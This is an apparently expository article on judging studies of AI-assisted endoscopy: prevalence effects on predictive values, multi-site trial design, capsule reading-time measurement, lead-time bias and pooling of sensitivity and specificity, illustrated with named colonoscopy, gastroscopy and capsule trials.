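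The effect of image quality is hard to isolate. *Impact of real-time artificial intelligence integration on detection of gastric lesions* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI with low-definition endoscopes, but it compared detection before and after AI was introduced at a single centre, so other changes could have affected the results. Researchers can also blur good recordings and run the AI again, which takes little effort but doesn't reproduce an old endoscope's lighting and colours. Poor images also make diagnosis harder for doctors, so an AI that loses accuracy on them could still be a useful aid if doctors lose more.

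### What prevalence does to a positive result

Suppose an AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% everywhere, and two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients.

| | Referral centre, 30% diseased | Screening clinic, 1.3% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 3,000 | 130 |
| Correct alarms | 2,700 | 117 |
| False alarms | 700 | 987 |
| PPV | 79% | 11% |
| NPV | 95.5% | 99.9% |

A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 here. In the referral centre, this raises the odds from 3:7 to 27:7. In the clinic, it raises them from 13:987 to 117:987, so a patient with a positive result is still probably healthy. To match the referral centre's PPV at the same sensitivity, the AI would need a specificity of about 99.7% in the clinic. The clinic's NPV is 99.9%, only slightly better than the 98.7% from calling every patient healthy.

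If eight or nine out of ten alarms are false, doctors may start ignoring them, and the AI's measured sensitivity would then matter little.

### Why sensitivity and specificity change as well

The calculation above assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. They often differ, because each is an average over different kinds of patient. Suppose an AI detects 95% of lesions larger than 10 mm and 75% of smaller ones. Its sensitivity is 89% where 70% of lesions are large, but 79% where only 20% are.

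Specificity also depends on the people without the disease, and referral can raise or lower it. Patients at referral centres may have cleaner bowels and better images, which would reduce false alarms. But if other doctors refer only patients with worrying lesions, the benign lesions at the referral centre will be the ones that look most like cancer, and specificity may be lower there than in a clinic.

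If a paper reports accuracy separately for each kind of lesion, another hospital can reweight the figures to match its own patients. This works only if accuracy for each kind is the same there as in the study, and different equipment or less careful cleaning could change it. To check this, researchers need external validation, which means testing the system on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.

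An early large example was GRAIDS, a Chinese system for detecting cancers of the oesophagus and stomach, which Luo and colleagues published in 2019. *The role of computer-assisted systems for upper-endoscopy quality monitoring*, a review, reports that Luo's team used just over a million images from 84,424 people at six hospitals, ranging from municipal to national level. Accuracy was 95.5% in the internal validation set, 92.7% in a prospective set, and between 91.5% and 97.7% in five external sets. Accuracy therefore did not fall sharply outside the system's home hospital, which had been a concern at the time.

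The results are less informative about screening. GRAIDS had a sensitivity of 94.2%, close to an expert's 94.5%, but a lower PPV than the expert. According to CancerNetwork's *AI-based Diagnostic Tool Shows Promise in Upper GI Cancer*, GRAIDS had an NPV of 97.8%, compared with 98.0%, 95.1% and 90.4% for three endoscopists. For any plausible specificity, that sensitivity and NPV imply that roughly a quarter of the test cases were cancers. The hospitals came from several tiers, but that proportion is far higher than any screening clinic would see.

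Luo and colleagues also suggested that GRAIDS could help non-experts perform as well as experts. To show this, a study would have to test non-experts using the system.

### CADLY2: AI in expert hands

Testing in referral centres can make an AI look better than it would be elsewhere, but a trial among experts can also make it look less useful. A perfect aid could raise the adenoma detection rate by only a ninth for doctors who already find an adenoma in 90% of the patients who have one, but by two-thirds for doctors who find one in 60% of such patients.

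CADLY2 is the clearest recent trial with expert endoscopists. Its patients had Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that affects about one person in 300. Many people with the condition have a lifetime colorectal cancer risk of around 50% despite regular colonoscopies, according to idw's *AI Not Automatically Better for Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2026). Hüneburg, van Bokhorst and colleagues randomised 757 patients at nine specialised centres in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain to colonoscopy with or without CAD EYE, a Fujifilm system that does both CADe and CADx (*Artificial intelligence-assisted detection and optical differentiation of colorectal lesions in Lynch syndrome*, 2026). The endoscopists knew which group each patient was in.

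Among the 733 patients in the main analysis, doctors found an adenoma in 123 of 364 with AI (33.8%) and 114 of 369 without it (30.9%). The odds ratio was 1.14 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.57, P = 0.41). When the trial tested the AI on classifying lesions, its sensitivity for neoplasia was 86% and its specificity 91%. The experts' optical diagnosis had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of about 92%, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*.

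For these CADx figures, the researchers counted serrated lesions as non-neoplastic, as the protocol specified. When they counted these lesions as neoplastic, sensitivity fell for both the AI and the experts. The trial also relied on each hospital's own pathologists, which is a particular weakness when diagnosing serrated lesions.

CADLY2 was a superiority trial, designed to show that AI finds more, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show equivalence, as the researchers warn. The counts give a difference of 2.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 10. The trial would have failed to show equivalence within a margin of five points either way, because the interval includes gains of up to about 10 points.

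The CADLY2 result doesn't show that CAD EYE works less well among experts than elsewhere. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 randomised trials, estimates that CAD EYE multiplies the ADR by 1.18. CADLY2's estimate is 1.09, but its interval runs from roughly 0.89 to 1.35 and so includes 1.18. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 18% relative increase from a baseline of 31%, the trial would have needed about 1,100 patients per group, three times as many as it had.

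The Bonn hospital's explanation, reported by idw, is that the examinations were so good that they left little room for improvement. This may be right, but CADLY2 did not include less experienced centres for comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy Surveillance for Lynch Syndrome*, a separate review by Hüneburg, van Bokhorst and colleagues, also gives some reason to doubt it. The review describes adenoma miss rates in these patients as exceptionally high even under intensive surveillance. If so, experts do miss adenomas, and the problem may be that the AI misses the same flat, subtle lesions.

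TIMELY, an earlier trial in Lynch syndrome, included six community and 11 academic centres. In *An artificial intelligence-assisted system versus white light endoscopy alone for adenoma detection*, Ortiz, Daca-Alvarez and colleagues report that the trial found an average of 0.64 adenomas per colonoscopy both with and without AI. This fits the idea that the type of lesion matters as well as the doctor's skill.

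### Taiwan, community clinics and veterans' hospitals

In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026), Hsu, Kuo and colleagues tested another system at four Taiwanese hospitals whose screening ADRs had averaged between 51% and 71%. Nearly two-thirds of the 1,356 patients had come because a faecal immunochemical test (FIT) had found blood in their stool. The ADR was 58.5% with AI and 53.3% without, a difference of 5.2 points (interval −0.1 to 10.5).

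The trial was designed mainly to show non-inferiority with a margin of ten points, and it did so easily. That margin was generous, because AI could have found adenomas in noticeably fewer patients and still counted as non-inferior. The trial narrowly failed to show superiority. Its target of 1,480 patients was set to detect a gain of 8.4 points, so it could easily have failed to confirm a real gain of about five points.

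In FIT-positive patients, the ADR was 65.3% with AI and 57.4% without (P = 0.02). These patients are the primary analysis population in the discussion section but an exploratory subgroup in the results section. Subtracting them from the totals gives an ADR for everyone else of 45.7% with AI and 46.5% without. A test of whether AI's effect differed between the two groups gives a P value of about 0.12, so the difference could be due to chance. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* (2023) covers a Spanish trial of 3,213 FIT-positive patients in which AI didn't significantly raise the ADR.

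Early trials in ordinary clinics were mostly disappointing. Wei, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy in the community (AI-SEE)*, randomised 769 patients at four community centres in the US. AI didn't significantly increase the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, but it increased the number of polyps found that were neither adenomas nor serrated lesions from 0.51 to 0.90 per colonoscopy.

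Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, placed GI Genius in Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit for three months. The doctors worked as usual and didn't know the researchers' hypotheses, though the unit isn't a community hospital. The study compared the change in adenoma detection rate (ADR) at that unit with the change at five other units without AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all the units.

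The largest study used the same idea but chose the sites at random. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compares 42 US Veterans Health Administration facilities that received GI Genius with 97 that did not. Across about 334,000 colonoscopies, the ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, according to *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News).

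The table shows these studies alongside a trial of 1,373 patients reported in the conference abstracts *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*. The odds ratios for the Taiwanese, US community and German trials are calculated from the published counts or percentages.

| Study | ADR without AI | ADR with AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADLY2, expert centres | 30.9% | 33.8% | 1.14 (0.83 to 1.57) |
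| Hsu and colleagues, Taiwan | 53.3% | 58.5% | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.53) |
| Conference abstract, high baseline ADR | 53.9% | 54.7% | 1.04 (0.83 to 1.30) |
| Wei and colleagues, US community centres | 37.2% | 35.9% | 0.95 (0.71 to 1.27) |
| Lux and colleagues, German practices | 32.9% | 34.5% | 1.07 (0.82 to 1.41) |
| Ladabaum and colleagues, Stanford | 41.8% (before) | 40.1% | 1.14 (0.83 to 1.56), adjusted for control sites |
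| Dominitz and colleagues, veterans' hospitals | 50.7% (before) | 54.9% | 1.22, adjusted for control sites |

In the last result, the adenoma detection rate was about 10% higher in relative terms than at the control facilities. The news report describes the result as a 22% higher likelihood of finding an adenoma, but 22% is the increase in the odds, based on the published rates.

The intervals of all six smaller studies include 1.22, so none contradicts the veterans' study. They also include 1, or just reach it in the Taiwanese trial, so none of the six alone can distinguish a modest benefit from none. Detecting an odds ratio of 1.22 from a baseline ADR of 35% takes about 1,700 patients per group, and the US community and German trials had fewer than 500. But five of the six estimates are below 1.22, so the average effect outside the veterans' system may well be smaller.

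Ladabaum and colleagues suggest that doctors in randomised trials may search more carefully with AI because they know they are being tested, while in routine use they may relax because they expect the software to catch what they miss. This could explain some of the failures. But routine use evidently doesn't always cancel the benefit. The veterans' study and the British COLO-DETECT trial also took place in routine practice, and GI Genius raised the ADR in COLO-DETECT, according to MDedge.

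Simple before-and-after studies are weaker evidence because they have no control group. At the rural hospital with three endoscopists, the ADR rose from 30.1% to 35.8% after the endoscopists began using AI, but the rise may reflect other changes, including the attention that comes with new equipment.

### Do weaker doctors gain more?

The best evidence that AI helps endoscopists outside expert centres comes from trainees. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a Hong Kong trial by Lau and colleagues in which 22 trainees had an adenoma detection rate of 57.5% with AI and 44.5% without. The relative gain was 58% for beginners and 36% for those who had done 200 to 500 procedures. However, trainees in a teaching hospital do not represent experienced doctors in small towns well, and the evidence on qualified doctors is less consistent.

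In the Taiwanese trial, AI raised the ADR by 10.1 points for doctors with fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies (P = 0.04) and by a non-significant 3.3 points for more experienced ones. These results do not establish that less experienced doctors gain more, because the difference between the two gains is 6.8 points with a standard error of about 5.9 (P about 0.25). The exploratory benefit for less experienced endoscopists in the 24-hospital gastroscopy trial warrants the same caution.

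*Impact of Artificial Intelligence‐Assisted Endoscopy on Screening for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancer* compared 17,662 people examined with AI to the same number of matched people examined without it. Doctors found 24 cancers with AI and ten without, but the increase was significant only among doctors with five to nine years' experience. The study didn't randomise patients, and with 34 cancers in total, a few more or fewer in either group would change the result.

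Lux and colleagues grouped examiners by their ADR instead of their experience. Those with an ADR below 25% gained 5.9 points with AI, and the others gained 0.9. Neither gain was significant, and the method exaggerates the first. The researchers took each examiner's ADR from the trial's own control group, which averaged only about 46 patients per examiner. With so few, an examiner whose true rate is 30% has nearly a one-in-four chance of scoring below 25% and being placed in the low group. That examiner's ADR would probably be higher in the AI group even if the AI had no effect, because of regression to the mean.

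The veterans' study avoided the problem by grouping doctors by their ADR before AI was introduced, and by grouping doctors at control facilities the same way. Among doctors who started below 40%, 55% reached that level at facilities with AI, compared with 20% at facilities without it. The 20% shows how many would have improved anyway. The ADR rose by a similar amount at every baseline level, even among doctors who started above 65%. Dominitz, who had expected weaker doctors to benefit more, told GI & Hepatology News that this was a surprise.

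The evidence from the veterans' hospitals is much stronger than the subgroup results from the small trials, so a low adenoma detection rate (ADR) does not yet reliably predict which qualified doctors will benefit from AI. This evidence also weakens the usual explanation for the CADLY2 results, though the veterans' hospitals were not treating Lynch syndrome.

### Choosing sites and reporting their results

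Investigators should choose sites that differ in the factors most likely to change the result, such as disease prevalence, endoscope models and doctors' experience. At least some sites should have supplied no training images. The number of sites matters for the same reason as the number of readers. If the benefit of AI varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of four points, the choice of hospitals alone adds a standard error of 2.3 points with three sites and 0.9 with 20, however many patients each site enrols.

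Randomising patients within each site keeps differences between hospitals from being mistaken for an effect of the AI. If investigators have to randomise whole hospitals, they need results from before the AI was introduced, as in the veterans' study.

Researchers should also measure each doctor's baseline adenoma detection rate (ADR) before the trial begins. An ADR based on 50 colonoscopies has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, while one based on 400 has a standard error of about 2.4. Dividing doctors into "low" and "high" groups loses information, so it's better to model the benefit as a function of the baseline rate and test whether it varies with that rate. This takes a large trial. With two groups of equal size, detecting a difference between their gains that is as large as the average gain requires about four times as many patients as detecting the average gain.

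The paper should then give a row for each site, with the number of patients, the share with disease, the equipment, who read the pathology, and the results with and without AI. Most single sites will have wide confidence intervals, so readers can't use the rows to rank hospitals, but a doctor can use them to find the hospital most like their own. Researchers also need to plan for gaps in routine records. In the German practices, the doctors hadn't noted the shape of more than half of the polyps, and the veterans' study had no data on polyp size or why each patient had come.

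## Measuring reading time, procedure time and time to diagnosis

Papers on AI in endoscopy describe at least four different quantities as savings of time.

| Quantity | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | An image reaches the software | The software returns a result |
| Reading time | A doctor opens a recording | The doctor finishes interpreting it |
| Procedure time | The endoscope goes in | The endoscope comes out |
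| Time to diagnosis | Symptoms begin, or the patient has a first endoscopy | Tests confirm the diagnosis |

Time saved on one of these measures often doesn't reduce the next. In the colonoscopy trial EAGLE, reported in *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*, the AI ran on remote computers, and the network added an average delay of 59.4 milliseconds. Halving that delay wouldn't shorten the examination, because the doctor still has to move the endoscope through the bowel. *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, a 2026 position statement, cites a system that processes 65 frames a second. At that speed, a recording of 50,000 frames takes about 13 minutes, not including any time the doctor spends checking the results. Even a large cut in the doctor's reading time leads to an earlier diagnosis only if the patient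 was waiting for that reading.

### Reading a capsule recording

Reading time is easiest to study in capsule endoscopy. The patient swallows a pill-sized camera, which takes tens of thousands of pictures as it passes through the small bowel, and a doctor reviews the recording later.

In *Gastroenterologist-Level Identification of Small-Bowel Diseases and Normal Variants by Capsule Endoscopy*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2019) had twenty gastroenterologists read recordings from 5,000 patients both in full and by reviewing only the images that an AI had picked out as abnormal. With the AI, the average number of images fell from 22,654 to 578, and the average reading time fell from 96.6 minutes to 5.9.

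The unaided doctors read slowly, at about four images a second. Reading the full recordings at ten images a second, the speed used in a later European trial, would have taken about 38 minutes. The reduction in reading time would then be 84% instead of 94%, which is still large.

With AI, the doctors identified 99.9% of patients with an abnormality, compared with 74.6% without it. These accuracy figures need more caution because the same 20 doctors set the reference standard. They re-examined a case only when the two readings disagreed, so a lesion missed in both counted as absent. About two-thirds of the increase in findings came from normal variants, such as swollen lymph vessels. Sensitivity for clinically significant lesions rose less, from 88.0% to 99.9%.

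In *AI-assisted capsule endoscopy reading in suspected small bowel bleeding*, Spada, Piccirelli and colleagues (2024) tested the same system prospectively on 133 patients at 14 European centres. One doctor read each patient's full recording, and a doctor at another centre read only the frames the AI had selected. Reading the small bowel took 33.7 minutes on average without AI and 3.8 with it. Doctors found a possible source of bleeding in 62.4% of patients without AI and 73.7% with it. For the lesions most likely to bleed, the figures were 41.4% and 43.6%, and the trial couldn't show that AI-assisted reading was non-inferior within its margin of one percentage point.

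Doctors who see only selected frames can't find a lesion that the software has left out. In the trial by Spada and colleagues, the software left out two of the 236 lesions that doctors found in the full recordings, or 0.8%. Doctors reading the shortened videos overlooked another 42 that were on the screen. The 236 lesions are a fairer test of the software than the 364 used for its reported sensitivity (362 of 364), because doctors had found most of the 364 in the shortened videos, which contain only frames the software selected. For bleeding lesions and this system, then, doctors missed far more lesions through oversight than through omitted frames. The trial doesn't establish the same for tumours or Crohn's disease.

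### The newest capsule studies

Two studies from 2026 found smaller savings. In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues (2026) used a capsule with a camera at each end on 242 patients in the UK. The AI cut the number of images by 84%, from about 96,700 to 15,400, but reading time fell by only 52%. One reason is that the doctors could play the full recording at up to 20 frames a second but the shortened one at no more than 10, because its frames were less repetitive.

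Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026) tested their open-source AI in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*. The AI drew boxes on the recording, but the doctor still had to watch all of it. Two experienced doctors read 249 recordings from six Japanese hospitals. One used AI for the first half of the cases, and the other used it for the second half. Reading time was 23% shorter with AI.

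| Study | What doctors viewed with AI | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Selected images | 96.6 | 5.9 | 74.6% | 99.9% |
| Spada and colleagues | Selected frames | 33.7 | 3.8 | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| Mushtaq and colleagues | A shortened recording | 38.1 | 18.3 | 85.2% | 95.3% |
| Miyazono and colleagues | The whole recording, with boxes | 17.9 | 13.7 | 86.4% | 98.8% |

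The sensitivities are per patient, except in the last row, where they are per lesion. They aren't comparable between rows, because the studies counted different abnormalities.

The 85.2% sensitivity for Mushtaq and colleagues differs from the figure in their paper, which reports 96.5% sensitivity and 85.3% specificity for unaided reading. These two numbers appear to be swapped. The unaided doctors missed 19 of 128 patients with a diagnosis, a sensitivity of 85.2%, and only switching the numbers back reproduces the paper's overall diagnostic rate of 46.7%. The paper concludes that AI improved specificity, but if the numbers are swapped, AI improved sensitivity and left specificity unchanged at 96.5%.

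Miyazono and colleagues argue that doctors should keep watching the unmarked stretches of the recording because the software misses some lesions. In their study, however, the software had already boxed every lesion that doctors recorded with AI. Either it had marked nearly every visible lesion, or the boxes drew the doctors' attention away from unmarked ones. If the boxes distracted the doctors, watching the whole recording takes about ten minutes longer than watching a selection and gives little extra protection against missed lesions.

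*Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 review, describes an international study by Saraiva and colleagues in which AI-assisted reading took an average of 203 seconds. The lesion detection rate was 96.1% with AI-assisted reading and 76.3% with conventional reading.

### What the stopwatch leaves out

Al-Juhani, Alzaki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Capsule Endoscopy for Obscure Small-Bowel Bleeding*, reviewed eight comparisons of AI-assisted and conventional reading. They used the reading times in Spada's trial to calculate that one doctor could read 126 capsules in eight hours with AI, up from 14. That assumes the doctor does nothing but watch the videos. If each patient also needs 15 minutes for checking the history, marking where the small bowel begins and ends, and writing the report, the doctor could read about 26 capsules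 with AI and 10 without, which is more than twice as many rather than nine times as many.

Studies differ in which of these tasks they time. Mushtaq and colleagues paused the timer while doctors marked landmarks and labelled images. In the Japanese study, extracting each video and running it through the AI took about an hour. The computer can do most of that unattended, but the average saving was only 4.2 minutes, so five minutes of staff time per case would cancel the saving.

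Checking false alarms also takes time. The Japanese system drew an average of 1,470 boxes per recording, and 63% of them didn't correspond to a confirmed lesion. The two doctors evidently dismissed these quickly, since their total time still fell. A trainee might take longer, and a doctor who mistakes a false alarm for a lesion may order another examination, which no reading-time study includes.

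The order of reading can also make AI appear to save time. In sequential reading, the aided time has to include the unaided first pass, because the doctor already knows the case by the second pass and timing that pass alone makes the AI look fast. The study by Mushtaq and colleagues has a weaker form of this problem. Its readers always read without AI first and reread the same videos with AI weeks or months later, so practice and memory may account for part of the time saved. Miyazono and colleagues avoided this by giving the two readings of each case to different doctors and having each doctor alternate between methods.

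Reading times with the device also have to be compared with those in normal practice. The FDA recommends that the control group use the same reading method as the group with the device. For capsule studies, this means fixing the playback speed and the number of images on the screen in advance, or at least reporting them, because a doctor can always save time by playing the recording faster.

For the same reason, a reading time means little without the accuracy achieved in that time. An early rapid-reading mode called Express View cut reading from 39.7 minutes to 19.7, but its sensitivity was 11 points lower than that of standard reading, according to Al-Juhani and colleagues. A later version cut reading from 71 minutes to 13 with about the same accuracy as standard reading. Accuracy also depends on specificity. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a 2026 review, cites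 pooled results in which AI-assisted reading had higher sensitivity than conventional reading (92.4% against 86.0%) but much lower specificity (53.7% against 99.8%). The 53.7% is far below the 96.5% in the UK study, and *From macroscopic screening to microscopic characterization*, another 2026 review, notes that AI's effect on specificity varies widely.

One solution is to set non-inferiority margins for sensitivity and specificity, and to claim a time saving only if the AI meets both. Another is to measure how long doctors take to reach a given accuracy. The position statement on colon capsules cites a single-centre study that did this and found that doctors needed 47 minutes without AI and 8 minutes with it.

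### Inspection time and treatment time

The total time of a live procedure includes some tasks that AI may shorten and others that it may lengthen. In a colonoscopy, the doctor inserts an endoscope, inspects the bowel while withdrawing the scope, and takes biopsies or removes polyps. If AI finds more polyps, the doctor has more to remove. In EAGLE, doctors removed 700 lesions from 417 patients with AI (1.68 per patient), compared with 517 from 424 patients without it (1.22 per patient). If each removal takes two minutes, the extra ones add almost a minute to the average procedure, even if inspection time stays the same.

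Equal total procedure times can also hide differences in how the time was spent. Procedures in the CADLY2 trial took 26.5 minutes in both arms, which is compatible with a shorter inspection and more time spent on removal. *Application value of transparent-cap-assisted colonoscopy*, a trial without AI, found that fitting a clear cap to the endoscope cut the average procedure from 18.6 minutes to 15.5, but withdrawal, when doctors inspect the bowel, took about six minutes in both groups. A reader who saw only the total times might have concluded that doctors inspected the bowel faster with the cap.

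Investigators need to stop the inspection clock whenever the doctor starts taking a biopsy or removing a lesion. If they record the procedures, someone who doesn't know the patient's group can time the inspection afterwards.

Inspection time also matters because doctors find more lesions when they look longer. Suppose a doctor finds 70% of the lesions present in six minutes, and each minute reveals the same fraction of the lesions not yet found. A seventh minute would raise the share found to about 75%. If AI leads doctors to spend that extra minute, perhaps because they stop to check its boxes, detection will improve by five points even if the AI never points out a lesion that the doctor would have missed. The patient benefits either way, but the doctor could have achieved the same gain by inspecting for a minute longer without AI.

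In the 24-hospital gastroscopy trial, examinations averaged 7.69 minutes with AI and 7.33 without. The extra 22 seconds may explain some of the improvement in completeness, but it is just as plausible that examinations took longer because endoscopists inspected more of the stomach.

The 1,373-patient colonoscopy trial in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* gives better evidence that AI can improve detection without a longer inspection. Doctors found sessile serrated lesions in 9.0% of patients with AI and 6.0% without it, while the median withdrawal time was nine minutes in both groups. But that time covers only patients who had no polyps removed. AI can change which patients those are, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable.

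Adjusting the detection rate for inspection time doesn't separate the effect of AI from the effect of longer inspection, because doctors slow down when they have already seen something suspicious. A better test would add a third group of patients, whose doctors must inspect without AI for as long as the doctors who use it.

### From first endoscopy to confirmed diagnosis

How much faster reading speeds up diagnosis depends on how long examinations wait to be read. Suppose a hospital performs 20 capsule examinations a week and a doctor has ten hours a week to read them. If each takes 45 minutes including the report, the doctor finishes 13, and the backlog grows by about seven a week. If AI cuts this to 20 minutes, all 20 take less than seven hours and the backlog shrinks, which could shorten patients' waits by weeks. In a hospital that already reads every capsule on the same day, the same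 AI would save each patient 25 minutes.

Delays before the examination may matter more than reading time. In patients with visible bleeding, a capsule examination within 48 hours finds the cause about 20% more often than one after 72 hours, according to *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool*, a 2026 study. Part of that difference may arise because doctors examine the patients with the heaviest bleeding first. Software used only after the capsule has passed can't shorten the delay before the examination.

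To measure time to diagnosis, researchers would take the dates of the first symptom or referral, the endoscopy, the finished report, the confirmed diagnosis and the first treatment from patient records. They would compare these dates between patients randomly assigned to AI-assisted or ordinary care. The analysis has to include patients who never get a diagnosis. Suppose that without AI, eight of ten patients are diagnosed after 20 days and the other two are never diagnosed. With AI, the same eight are diagnosed after 20 days and the other two after 60. The average among diagnosed patients rises from 20 days to 28, although nobody was diagnosed later. Comparing the share of all patients diagnosed by each day avoids this error.

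To estimate how much earlier AI could have led to the diagnosis of a missed cancer, researchers can find patients with cancer who had an apparently normal endoscopy in the years before diagnosis, and run the AI on the stored recording. If the AI marks the cancer in a recording made 18 months before diagnosis, it might have brought the diagnosis forward by up to 18 months, provided a doctor had acted on the mark.

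None of the eight capsule studies reviewed by Al-Juhani and colleagues measured time to diagnosis or treatment. The review covers only suspected small-bowel bleeding, so other studies may have measured this for AI in colonoscopy or gastroscopy. The trials in earlier sections mostly compared what doctors found during an examination, which can't show how much sooner, if at all, patients are diagnosed when doctors use AI.

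### Lead-time bias

Even when a diagnosis does come earlier, longer survival after diagnosis does not necessarily mean a longer life. Suppose a man develops symptoms of stomach cancer, is diagnosed at 66 and dies at 70, four years later. If an AI had helped a doctor find the same cancer when he was 65, and earlier treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70. He would have survived five years after diagnosis, but only because he learned of his cancer a year earlier. That extra year is called lead time, the amount of time by which the diagnosis came earlier.

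The effect on published survival rates can be large. Suppose the deaths of 100 patients are spread evenly over the ten years after their usual date of diagnosis, so five-year survival is 50%. If AI leads to every patient being diagnosed a year earlier but doesn't change when any of them die, the five-year mark falls four years after the usual date of diagnosis, when 60 patients are still alive. Five-year survival rises to 60%, and average survival rises from five years to six.

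Researchers can avoid this bias by measuring time from an event whose date AI can't change. In a randomised trial, that is the date of randomisation. They then count deaths from the cancer among everyone assigned to each group, including people who were never diagnosed with it.

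## Reporting sensitivity and specificity across several studies

Reviews of AI in endoscopy often report sensitivity and specificity as separate ranges, such as "sensitivity 70% to 95%, specificity 60% to 95%". These ranges don't show which values came from the same study, so readers may wrongly conclude that the best systems reach 95% on both. Two studies could produce these ranges, one with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the other with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In that case, no system reached the top of both ranges or fell to the bottom of both.

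Ranges in published reviews lose the same information. In their 2026 review of AI for early gastric cancer, Liu and colleagues found four studies, led by Cho, Tang, Gong and Dong, that had tested a system on external images.

| Study | Early cancers identified | Other images identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cho, 2019 | 13 of 31 (42%) | 136 of 169 (80%) |
| Tang, 2020 | 678 of 757 (90%) | 659 of 757 (87%) |
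| Gong, 2023 | 165 of 204 (81%) | 1,104 of 1,223 (90%) |
| Dong, 2023 | 117 of 126 (93%) | 211 of 312 (68%) |

These results range from 42% to 93% for sensitivity and from 68% to 90% for specificity. Dong's system had both the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, perhaps because its threshold was low. Cho's system missed more than half of the cancers, and its specificity wasn't unusually high. The ranges don't show this difference between the two systems.

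Chance also widens the range of reported results. If ten studies test a system whose true sensitivity is 90%, each on 40 diseased cases, their results will typically run from about 83% to 97%. With 100 such studies, they would run from about 78% to 100%. The range therefore tends to widen as studies accumulate, even though the average becomes more certain. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of different artificial intelligence models for early gastric cancer* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports sensitivities from 28% to 100% across 26 studies. One study with 100% sensitivity included only three cancers.

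### Why results from different studies may not be comparable

Two equally good systems will have different sensitivities if their developers chose different thresholds, or if one team counted images and the other counted patients. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopic Diagnosis of Upper Gastrointestinal Precancerous Lesions*, Bai, Huang and colleagues pooled per-image, per-video and per-patient results into a single estimate.

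Studies may also define the disease differently. *Artificial intelligence in endoscopic prediction of submucosal invasion in gastric neoplasms* (Long, Zeng and Qiu, 2026) reviews systems that predict whether a stomach cancer has grown into the submucosa, the layer beneath the lining. Some studies counted any such growth as invasion, while others used a threshold of 500 µm. A cancer that had grown 300 µm into the submucosa could count as positive in one study and negative in another.

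The imaging mode and the reference standard matter too. In the review by Bai and colleagues, sensitivity was 87.5% under white light and 96.0% with filtered or magnified images. Nearly all the studies used pathology as the reference standard, but one used visual grading for intestinal metaplasia.

A team can also exaggerate its model's accuracy by trying several models on its test set and publishing the best. If many teams do this, pooling their results averages the exaggeration instead of removing it. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models in papers with external tests tend to be the better-performing ones.

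### Leaving out uncertain readings

A study can also report higher accuracy by counting only the readings that doctors were sure of. *White Light, Magnifying Endoscopy, Endocytoscopy, and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis of Early Colorectal Cancer* (Tamura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) gives results for all readings and for confident readings alone, which shows the size of the effect. Ten endoscopists judged whether each of 66 bowel lesions was a cancer that had grown deep into the submucosa. They saw a white-light image first, then increasingly magnified images, and finally the output of a CADx system. At each stage they gave a diagnosis and recorded whether they were about 90% sure of it.

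With white light alone, the reported accuracy was 82.7% for all readings and 93.2% for the 40.2% of readings that doctors made with high confidence. The 82.7% appears to be a misprint, because accuracy must lie between sensitivity (83.9%) and specificity (84.4%), which together imply 84.2%. The table uses 84.2%, and its last column is calculated by subtraction.

| | All 660 readings | High-confidence readings | The remaining readings |
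|---|---|---|---|
| White light | 84.2% | 93.2% of 265 | 78% of 395 |
| After seeing the AI's output | 88.9% | 95.4% of 498 | 69% of 162 |

A reviewer who compared the white-light figure for confident readings with the AI-aided figure for all readings would wrongly conclude that AI made the doctors worse. The same mistake is possible with software that doesn't always return a result, including several systems for classifying polyps. A study should report how many readings it excluded and what the accuracy would be with them included.

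### How the pooling models work

The simplest way to pool studies is to average the sensitivities and the specificities separately. For the two studies in the opening example, the averaged result looks worse than either study's own result. The diagnostic odds ratio in the table is the odds of a positive result in diseased cases divided by the odds of a positive result in disease-free cases, so a higher value means the test separates the two groups better.

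| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 95% | 60% | 28.5 |
| Second study | 70% | 95% | 44.3 |
| Average of the percentages | 82.5% | 77.5% | 16.2 |
| Average of the log odds | 86.9% | 84.2% | 35.5 |

Most recent reviews use a bivariate random-effects model, which works with log odds and handles both measures together.

1. The model converts each study's sensitivity and specificity, p, to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
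2. It uses the counts to allow for chance within each study. A study that found 9 of 10 cancers therefore has less influence than one that found 900 of 1,000.
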